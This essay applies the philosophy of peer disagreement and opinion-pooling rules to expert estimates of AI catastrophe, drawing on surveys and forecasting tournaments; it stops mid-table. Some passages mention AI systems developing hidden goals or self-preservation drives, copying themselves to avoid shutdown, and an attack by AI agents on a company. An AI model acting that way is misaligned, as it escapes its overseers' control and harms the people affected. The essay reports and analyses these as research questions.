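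Critics say the independence principle makes it too hard to dismiss some claims that are plainly wrong. Justin adapts an example from Kelly in which Rory, a copy-editor, hears from a normally sensible colleague that the Black Death never happened. She obviously shouldn't start to doubt it, but her best reason for thinking him wrong is her overwhelming evidence that it did happen, and the principle seems to forbid her to use that evidence. Christensen's solution is to look for an explanation outside the dispute, such as that the colleague might be joking or have lost a bet. Justin prefers to narrow the principle, so that people set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question. If Rory counts the colleague as her equal on common historical knowledge, she has to set that knowledge aside, but she may still rely on a detailed article about the plague that he hasn't read.

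This narrower principle would let Ruth count her extra reading in her favour when she disagrees with a colleague who knows machine learning as well as she does but has never read the arguments about catastrophe. It doesn't help her against Daniel, who has read what she has.

She might try to dismiss Daniel's 1% as the diner dismisses $450, by saying that he has skipped a common-sense check, since nobody should be 99% sure how an unprecedented technology will turn out. But Daniel might say that she has skipped one too. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so he might think that anyone who arrives at 60% should assume they have made a mistake.

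Neither check is nearly as good as the diner's. If we accepted Ruth's, nobody could be confident that any new invention is safe, which is too strong. Daniel's relies on a record that could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to list it. The diner could also assume that her friend had overlooked the check, whereas Ruth and Daniel have both heard both arguments many times. If Ruth may dismiss Daniel on these grounds, he may do the same to her, and the independence principle favours neither of them. Unlike Elga's diners, they also have no record of past disagreements to fall back on.

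Some risk estimates fail a check as simple as the diner's. If a researcher gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 10% chance of catastrophe at any time, Ruth could safely conclude he had made a mistake, since catastrophe at any time includes catastrophe by 2050. But neither 1% nor 60% contains such an error. An estimate can be very low or very high without giving anyone an independent reason to reject it.

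### Disputes with no neutral ground

Elga argues that the equal weight view still allows people to hold firm opinions on politics and philosophy, because in deep disputes they seldom count their opponents as peers. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone who seemed thoughtful and well informed, hardly anyone could hold such opinions.

His example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann thinks Beth is clever, honest and well informed. But they have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get it wrong. The diners, by contrast, disagree about one sum but agree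 about how to do arithmetic.

One can object that Ann should treat all the linked questions as one big disagreement and set aside her reasoning about all of them. Elga replies that if she did, she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. She might still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they disagree about whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics. So the equal weight view does not determine how she should respond to the larger dispute.

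Disagreements about AI catastrophe extend to related questions in much the same way. Ruth and Daniel are likely to disagree about how soon AI systems could outperform people at most work. They may also disagree about whether training can give a system goals its developers didn't intend, whether tests would reveal such goals, and whether a company would hold back a profitable system that failed the tests. If Ruth thinks Daniel is wrong about all four questions, she has a reason to expect him to be wrong about catastrophe, and he has the same reason to discount her view. If they set those questions aside, they can judge each other only by their careers, publications and skill at building models, and they also dispute whether that skill helps anyone foresee a catastrophe.

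Elga's argument gives Ruth less support than she might hope. If she has no neutral way to judge Daniel, the equal weight view doesn't require her to move towards him, but she also has no neutral reason to think she is the better judge. Daniel could make the same case for staying at 1%, so the argument would let both keep their estimates even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

Their dispute also probably does not go as deep as Ann and Beth's. Elga makes his exception only for people with almost no common ground. He says that when people disagree about just a few linked questions, the equal weight view does require them to give each other's opinions significant weight. Ruth and Daniel agree about how developers train today's systems and probably about what most published experiments found. They might even agree on an experiment to show whether a particular test can detect a hidden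 goal, whereas Ann and Beth have no comparable way to decide whether people have souls.

Elga's account also suggests which colleagues should worry Ruth most. A colleague might share her views on timing, on unintended goals and on the weakness of current tests, yet still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. She can't explain away his estimate by pointing to mistakes on those questions, because she agrees with his answers. His disagreement should change her estimate much more than Daniel's does.

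### Philosophers disagree about disagreement

Ruth might reasonably ask why she should listen to the conciliationists when so many of their own colleagues think they are wrong. Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, builds an objection on this. Conciliationists hold that people who recognise each other as peers and disagree about a claim should suspend judgement about it. Philosophers who recognise each other as peers disagree about conciliationism, so by that rule they should suspend judgement about it.

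Elga later proposed that conciliationists needn't apply their rule to itself, because any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to be dogmatic about its own correctness. Dixon replies that several philosophers, including other conciliationists, reject this argument, so conciliationists should suspend judgement about it too. He expects every other defence to fail in the same way, because philosophers almost never agree on anything substantial.

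Justin answers that Dixon relies on too crude a version of the theory. People can hold a view with more or less confidence, rather than only believing it or suspending judgement, so giving weight to one's peers means moving towards a weighted average of their credences. Suppose eight philosophers out of ten give conciliationism 85% and the other two give it 5%, for an average of 69%. A conciliationist could adopt that figure, fully respect the disagreement and still think the theory more likely true than false.

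This shows that conciliationism doesn't have to undermine itself. Whether it does in practice depends on what philosophers think of it, and Justin himself says its reception has been largely negative since its early years. If most of the philosophers who have studied it gave it low odds, averaging would leave its supporters with low odds as well. Christensen told the website 3:16 AM that he is much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it permits.

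The objection matters less to Ruth than to a philosopher who wants to defend the theory. Dixon concedes that it shows only that supporters of conciliationism can't rationally believe the theory while the disagreement lasts, not that it is false. The objection also doesn't undermine the case of the two diners, which even some prominent opponents of conciliationism find compelling. Even if Ruth suspends judgement about the general theory, she still has to decide whether her own situation is like the diners'.

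### Where the theories meet

The rival theories differ less than their names suggest. According to *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012), conciliationists think that one should move towards a peer in every disagreement, while their opponents hold only that in some possible disagreements one should move less far or not at all. An opponent can therefore agree that the diners should split their confidence and that Ruth should lower her estimate. Kelly's total evidence view requires people to move towards a peer at least some of the time. So does the theory of Jennifer Lackey, another critic of conciliationism, who weighs how well supported a belief is against how sure one can be that the dissenter is a peer.

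In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) argues that some difficulties with the independence principle also arise for less conciliatory theories, and for any account of how people should respond to signs that their thinking has gone wrong. Ruth can't avoid these difficulties just by picking a different theory.

On most of these theories, Ruth should come down at least somewhat from 60% if she regards her colleagues as equals, and Daniel should raise his 1% if he regards Ruth as an equal. The main exception is Kelly's 2005 position. In its most extreme form, a person who has judged the evidence correctly may ignore her peers altogether. But a person who has judged it wrongly should still change her mind, and Ruth can't rule out that she is that person. Elga notes that everyone accepts that she should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind,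 and that the dispute is over how much further she should move if she still finds them unconvincing.

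## Are sceptical colleagues equals on this question?

If Ruth's colleagues are as likely as she is to be right about catastrophe, she has good reason to move towards their estimates. Whether they are as likely to be right depends on what a person needs to know to judge the question, and nobody learns all of that in a single profession.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and asked them to work out why. According to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, they disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

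Ruth's fifteen years in machine learning should help her judge how fast AI will improve and how training shapes what a system does. That experience is little help in judging whether a pathogen could kill every human being, or how governments behave under pressure. To judge what goals AI systems might develop, she also needs to know the specific arguments about loss of control, and someone can spend a career in machine learning without encountering them. Estimating the probability of any of this takes a further skill, which forecasters practise but most scientists don't.

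Field quotes Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%, as saying that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch of the subject and not automatically in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. He is explaining why sceptical AI researchers may be wrong, but his point also applies to alarmed ones, who may know every argument about loss of control and still know nothing about epidemics or politics.

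People who work in security are not obviously calmer than Ruth's colleagues. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports on its survey of national security professionals. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. Each respondent could have a different threshold, so the 61% can't be compared with anyone's estimate of the risk.

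### What Field's respondents knew

Ruth may suspect that her colleagues are sceptical because they haven't looked into the matter. Field's 2025 survey partly tested that suspicion. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Most of those he contacted had published at the NeurIPS conference, and he added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded his study. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%.

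Field asked how well respondents knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard of the safety term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost anything. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, and 33% for the "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI to reliably pursue human values and interests. The share who said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well was 21%, which Field's abstract wrongly reports as the share who had heard of it.

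People can know an idea without knowing its name. Of the same respondents, 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Some of them very probably do this in their work. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the term for the argument behind that claim.

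Field also asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of opinion. Respondents who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. He calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives of their own and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

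The clusters overlap more than one would expect from their labels. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. A colleague who tells Ruth that the danger is exaggerated may still think it is worth researching.

Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. They were also less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

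About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% of them who agreed with the statement about turning AIs off were only about four people. The sample also included at most ten safety researchers, who disagreed strongly with the statement. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%. The gap between people who knew the term and people who didn't would then fall from 26 points to 16. The other 10 points would come from ten people whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship.

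### Does reading make people worry?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. His results fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if people who were already worried were more likely to read the research. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares citing safety specialists to citing philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers are theists. Many philosophers of religion presumably believed in God before they chose the subject.

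Field ran an experiment that could have helped separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked about the nine statements before and after the reading. Three were warnings: an older essay by Bill Joy about technology in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human extinction nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in Field's survey means AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the *Wired* article.

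Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent five minutes on an excerpt, whereas Ruth spent months studying. The experiment therefore can't show that a sceptic who studied the literature properly would stay a sceptic. But it doesn't support the idea that her colleagues would change their minds if they saw the arguments. The AI Impacts survey, which had a far larger sample, also counts against that idea, since respondents who had barely thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else.

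Familiarity with a literature may also not be a qualification. An astronomer who has never read a book on astrology is no worse a judge of whether horoscopes work. Some sceptics would say much the same about the literature on loss of control, and Ruth would answer that this literature, unlike astrology, is sound. She may well be right, but its soundness is part of what she and the sceptics disagree about, so under the independence principle she should set aside her own reasoning about it.

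### Sceptics who did the reading

The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further than Field by getting sceptics and worried experts to spend weeks or months on each other's arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

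The table shows the tournament's estimates beside figures from the Institute's current panel. The estimates for extinction caused by AI come from 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, and those for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity come from a post Hadshar wrote with the Institute. The current panel's figures come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site, citing Bloomberg.

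| Study | Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% | 2.13% |
| 2026 panel | AI kills at least 10% of people | 5% | 2.4% |

Participants in the tournament had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. The experts were also more pessimistic about threats in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters. So a difference in outlook that has little to do with AI may explain part of the gap between their AI forecasts.

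The 2023 project was smaller and more intensive. The Institute calls it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the Institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median worried participant spent 31.

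The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

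The Institute's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the one Ruth uses. It covered extinction and a collapse so deep that the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It left out a permanent loss of control without such a collapse, so Ruth would probably have given a figure below 60% on the Institute's question.

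These sceptics had read the material and, in the Institute's judgement, could summarise the other side's arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't explain their doubts. But one reader of the study noticed that their summary left out the claim that opened the worried group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission matters because each side then thinks the other has the longer chain of assumptions. If catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 17%. If safety requires five such things, the probability of catastrophe is about 83%.

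The Institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted such demonstrations because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A sceptic can honestly say that evidence would move him and still expect his estimate to be far below 20% in 2030.

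Their disagreement shrank when the Institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried participants expected that around 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

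Ruth's 60% estimate has no deadline. A colleague who tells her "0.1% by 2100" may think most of the danger comes after 2100, so she should ask him what he expects after that date before deciding how much they disagree. Some of the sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The Institute chose both groups for their disagreement, so their medians don't measure how common either view is. Most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than machine learning researchers like Daniel. But the project shows that capable people can study the case for catastrophe, understand most of it and remain unpersuaded.

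### How the forecasts have fared

If either side had clearly better foresight, Ruth could give it more weight. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares them with the predictions.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than expected on three standard tests. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

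The experts did better, but it is easy to overstate by how much. If we treat each group's figures as one person's forecasts and multiply the ratios for the four questions, the result favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But that assumes the four results were independent, and they weren't, because they all depended on how fast AI would improve. If we count them as one result, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

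More recent forecasts seem to have had the same fault. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that, judging by recent benchmark performance, the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence.

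Ruth can reasonably trust slow forecasts less because of this. If a colleague's only reason for giving a low estimate is that dangerous AI is centuries away, and he thought in 2022 that the Olympiad result was very unlikely by 2025, he should reconsider the estimate. But it doesn't follow that her 60% is right. To see why, write the forecast as

*P*(catastrophe by 2100) = *P*(powerful AI by 2100) × *P*(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI),

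ignoring catastrophes from weaker systems. The median sceptic in the 2023 project gave 90% for powerful AI and 0.12% for catastrophe, which implies about 0.13% for catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. If he became certain that it would arrive, and changed nothing else, his forecast would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. He could only get anywhere near Ruth's figure by changing his mind about what happens once such systems exist, and a mathematics medal is weak evidence about that.

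In practice he should probably change something else too, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The panel's survey of May and June 2026 asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. So these experts think speed matters a great deal. But even their rapid-progress figure is a sixth of Ruth's, although the two again cover different outcomes.

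The superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than they once did, but they are not much more worried about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Yet their estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about half the experts' and hardly above the superforecasters' figure from 2022. Their scepticism about that outcome therefore can't come from expecting slower progress than the experts do. They also think smaller disasters are likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, against the median expert's 62%.

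The panel answered before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack resembles the demonstrations the 2023 sceptics had asked for. Their next answers will be better evidence of how they respond to such demonstrations than anything they said beforehand.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate people had all been worried, or all calm, Ruth would have had an independent reason to follow them. But neither side was clearly better at forecasting, and Ruth has less evidence in her own case unless she wrote down her predictions about AI in 2022 and can check them.

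### Selection and incentives on both sides

Ruth might look to AI safety specialists instead, since they know the arguments about loss of control best. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed people due to attend. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Their probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

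According to the survey's notes, this is a self-selected group, probably made up of people who had already concluded that the risk deserves their attention. Someone who read the arguments at 25 and thought them worthless would have gone to work on something else and would not have been invited. One reader complained that the organisers had also favoured people from one intellectual circle, and the person who replied for the summit accepted that as fair for an event about existential risk. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the 2023 AI Impacts median, so by that measure the group included no real sceptics.

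The specialists may be right despite this selection, but their number adds little evidence beyond the arguments that persuaded them, which Ruth has already considered. Even in this group, at least three quarters of the answers were 50% or lower, so her 60% would put her in the most worried quarter, and she can't say that the people who know the subject best agree with her.

The people who build AI systems are also self-selected. Someone who believes that a technology will probably kill everyone is less likely to take a job speeding it up, though some join the companies to make them safer. Employees then have salaries, shares and friendships that are harder to defend if the risk is high. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27 on a five-point scale. But they also disagreed more strongly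 than academics or safety researchers with the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time, which commercial bias alone doesn't explain. Both results are weak evidence because the sample included fewer than 20 people from industry.

Worried people also have something to lose by changing their minds. In the discussion of the 2023 project, one commenter argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a strong motive to believe it. A superforecaster, by contrast, would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This difference is real but probably smaller than the commenter thought, since superforecasters value a reputation for not getting carried away. Both groups also face social pressure. In the same project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their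 minds. The Institute suspects that participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish that from simple conformity.

Motives also don't clearly separate the sceptics from the alarmed. Insider.gr reports that the head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone could cite either his safety work or his pay from a company that builds frontier AI as a reason to dismiss him, and could cite the same facts if he had said the opposite.

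Ruth can give extra weight to people whose estimates go against their interests. An engineer with a large shareholding who says 40%, or a safety specialist who says 2%, has had a reason to look for mistakes in that conclusion. By the same rule, she should ask what she would lose by lowering her own estimate from 60%. If she has given talks, won grants or made friends because of her concern, she should be less confident in that estimate.

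### Judging colleagues with their numbers hidden

Ruth needs a way to assess her colleagues that doesn't depend on her being right. She can mostly do this by hiding their estimates. For each colleague, she writes down what he has studied, how his past predictions turned out, what he stands to gain or lose, and whether he can explain the cases for a high and a low estimate in terms that supporters of each would accept. Then she rates him above, below or level with herself on each question the estimate depends on: how fast AI will improve, what goals it will have, whether it could overpower everyone, and how society will respond.

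Ruth has to mark herself and the people who agree with her by the same rules as the sceptics. A sceptic who has never met the argument behind instrumental convergence might get a lower mark for his judgement about an AI's goals, and so should an alarmed colleague who took his 70% estimate from friends. Ruth may find that she deserves a high mark on goals but a low one on whether an AI could kill everyone, because she has only read other AI researchers' opinions on that question.

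She should look at her colleagues' estimates only after that. If she then wants to lower a colleague's mark because his estimate is 1%, she is using her own conclusion to judge him.

People will still disagree about how much it helps to have read the literature on loss of control. Ruth can mark her colleagues twice, once counting that reading and once leaving it out. A colleague who falls below her only when she counts it is a doubtful case, and she should give him some weight but perhaps less than an equal's. Daniel has done the same reading as Ruth, so leaving it out doesn't change how he compares with her. She has to treat him as a peer unless his past predictions or his interests give her a reason to mark him lower that she would also accept against someone on her own side.

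## How far should a high estimate move?

If Ruth has to treat a colleague as a peer, she still needs to know how far to move from 60%. Opinion pooling rules combine several people's probabilities into one. For Ruth's 60% and one colleague's 10%, three of the best-known rules give 35%, 29% and 14%.

### Two kinds of average

The linear average is the ordinary mean, here (60 + 10) / 2 = 35%. If Ruth trusts one estimate more than the other, she can multiply each by a weight, as long as the weights add up to 100%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) uses these weights to describe the philosophical positions on disagreement. A steadfast person gives her own estimate a weight near 100%, and a deferential person gives hers a weight near zero. Philosophers usually take the equal weight view to mean an even split.

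To take the geometric mean of odds, Ruth first converts each probability to odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her 60% becomes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and her colleague's 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. She multiplies the two and takes the square root, which gives about 0.41. (With *n* people she would take the *n*th root.) To turn the odds back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds, and 0.41 / 1.41 is about 29%.

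The two averages differ most when someone gives a very low estimate. If the colleague is Daniel, at 1%, the linear average is about 30%, and it would still be about 30% if he had said one in a million. The geometric mean of odds is 11% for Daniel's 1% and 0.12% for one in a million. This sensitivity is arguably a virtue, since 1% and one in a million are very different risks. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that changing the form of the question can lower people's extinction estimates by a factor of nearly a million, so an average this sensitive to tiny numbers may mostly reflect how the question was asked.

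The odds rule fails if anyone answers 0%. Multiplying by odds of zero gives zero, so a single such answer fixes the group's estimate at 0% whatever everyone else thinks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 AI Impacts answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one respondent in twenty must have entered 0% or very close to it. Ruth could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend on the number she chose. If one colleague in twenty answers 0%, replacing that answer with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the group's odds by about 30%.

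Linear averaging works with zeros but has other faults. Easwaran and colleagues point out that the result can depend on the order in which Ruth hears from people. If she averages her 60% with a colleague's 10%, and then averages the result with Daniel's 1%, she gets 18%. If she hears from Daniel first, she gets 20%, and if she averages all three at once, she gets 24%. To avoid this, she would have to remember how many opinions her current estimate includes.

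Ruth's answer also depends on whether she averages conclusions or the steps that lead to them. Suppose she reaches 60% by giving powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving and catastrophe a two-thirds chance if it does. Her colleague reaches 10% from 50% and 20%. Averaging their conclusions gives 35%, while averaging each step and then multiplying gives 70% × 43%, or about 30%.

### Which number is the field's?

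If Ruth is instead one of 100 people with equal weight, and the other 99 all estimate 10%, the linear average falls to (60 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 10.5%, and the geometric mean of odds to 10.2%. Her months of reading then move the group's estimate by at most half a percentage point.

In the 2024 survey, though, 10% was the median, and Portfolio gives the mean as 18.3%. If the other 99 have a mean of 18.3%, the linear average including Ruth is 18.7%, not 10.5%. A researcher who believes in linear averaging should use the mean, because averaging her own estimate with the median treats her estimate differently from everyone else's.

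The geometric mean of odds would give a third figure for the field. Suppose three colleagues answer 1%, 10% and 25%, the quartiles that Hanania gives for the 2024 survey. Their median is 10%, their mean is 12% and the geometric mean of their odds is about 7%. So "the field thinks 10%" already depends on how someone chose to pool the answers before Ruth began her own calculation.

### A colleague's estimate as evidence

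An average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a case from Christensen in which this seems wrong. A doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose for a patient. An equally qualified colleague, at her request, works it out separately and is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague has just confirmed her answer.

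Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule, which they call Upco, that treats the other person's credence as a piece of evidence. If one person's credence is *x* and the other's is *y*, both should move to

*xy* / (*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)).

The two doctors rise to 99.8%. For Ruth and her colleague the formula gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. You multiply your odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Easwaran and colleagues assume that the chance of hearing *y* from a colleague is proportional to *y* if the claim is true and to 1 − *y* if it is false. On that assumption, a colleague is nine times as likely to answer 10% if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Ruth therefore divides her odds of 1.5 by nine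 and gets 1/6, or a probability of 14%.

If two people start on the same side of 50%, Upco moves them both further from 50% than either started. Two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should both become 69% sure. Two researchers who each put catastrophe at 10% should both drop to 1.2%. Ruth and her colleague are on opposite sides of 50%, so they end up between their starting points.

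The drop to 1.2% makes sense only if each researcher has found separate evidence against catastrophe. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If both people have the same evidence, the rule counts it twice. For example, if two people each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six, the rule would move them both to one in 26.

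Easwaran and colleagues deal with this by moving the neutral point, the answer that carries no information. In the basic formula it is 50%. But suppose some friends are planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where they assume 80% of days are sunny. They already expect an 80% chance of sun before anyone checks the forecast, so if one of them says "80%", the others learn nothing. Only a higher or lower figure should change their estimates.

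Ruth's result depends heavily on this choice. If the neutral point is 50%, her colleague's 10% brings her down to 14%. If it is 20%, she drops only to 40%, and if it is 10%, she stays at 60%. If people who knew nothing special about AI would start at 1%, her colleague's 10% means that he has found reasons for alarm, and Ruth should move up to 94%. The Californians can look up how often the sun shines, but Ruth has no such record for new technologies that might end human control, and the right starting point is a large part of what she and her colleagues disagree about.

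She could instead apply the rule to their opinions about what the evidence supports, as Easwaran and colleagues suggest for people who have the same data but interpret it differently. Say that Ruth and her colleague agree that the published evidence supports either 65% or 5%. Ruth is eleven-twelfths sure that it supports 65%, which gives her 60% overall, and he is eleven-twelfths sure that it supports 5%, which gives him 10%. They are equally confident in opposite readings, so Upco makes the two readings equally likely, and both people end at 35%. For two researchers who have read the same papers, this version fits much better than the one that gives 14%. But if the higher reading were 80% instead of 65%, with both overall estimates unchanged, the same procedure would give 17%.

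### Colleagues who share their sources

Upco gives absurd results when Ruth applies it to many colleagues as though each had reached 10% independently. With ten colleagues and a neutral point of 50%, her estimate drops to about one in 2.3 billion, even though each of them puts the probability at 10%.

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains why experts' opinions tend to be similar. Experts often have similar training, use similar methods and see the same data, and even those who rely on different indicators will agree if the indicators are correlated. An AI researcher's estimate of 10% may also partly reflect what she thinks her colleagues believe, because the AI Impacts question asks for a probability without telling respondents to disregard other people's opinions.

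Easwaran and colleagues show what goes wrong in that case. One person's estimate is 80%, and two others each estimate 60%. If she uses Upco on the two 60% estimates, she reaches 90%. But if the other two have already compared notes and each moved to 69%, and she then counts both, she reaches 95%. The extra five points come entirely from counting the same opinions twice.

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent opinions. Suppose each of *n* people makes errors of the same typical size, with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is then

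(*s*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *k* fully independent people would have a variance of *s*² / *k*. If we set the two equal and solve for *k*, we get

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*k* equals *n* when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated, since everyone then makes the same error. If *r* is 0.2, the 1,489 pooled answers from the 2024 survey are worth 1,489 / 298.6, or about five independent opinions. Surveying ten times as many researchers would hardly help, because *k* can never exceed 1 / *r*, which is five here. Broomell and Budescu credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

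If Ruth counts her colleagues as five people at 10%, her linear average is (60 + 5 × 10) / 6, or about 18%. The table lists this average with the earlier results, using a neutral point of 50% for Upco.

| Ruth's 60% combined with | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
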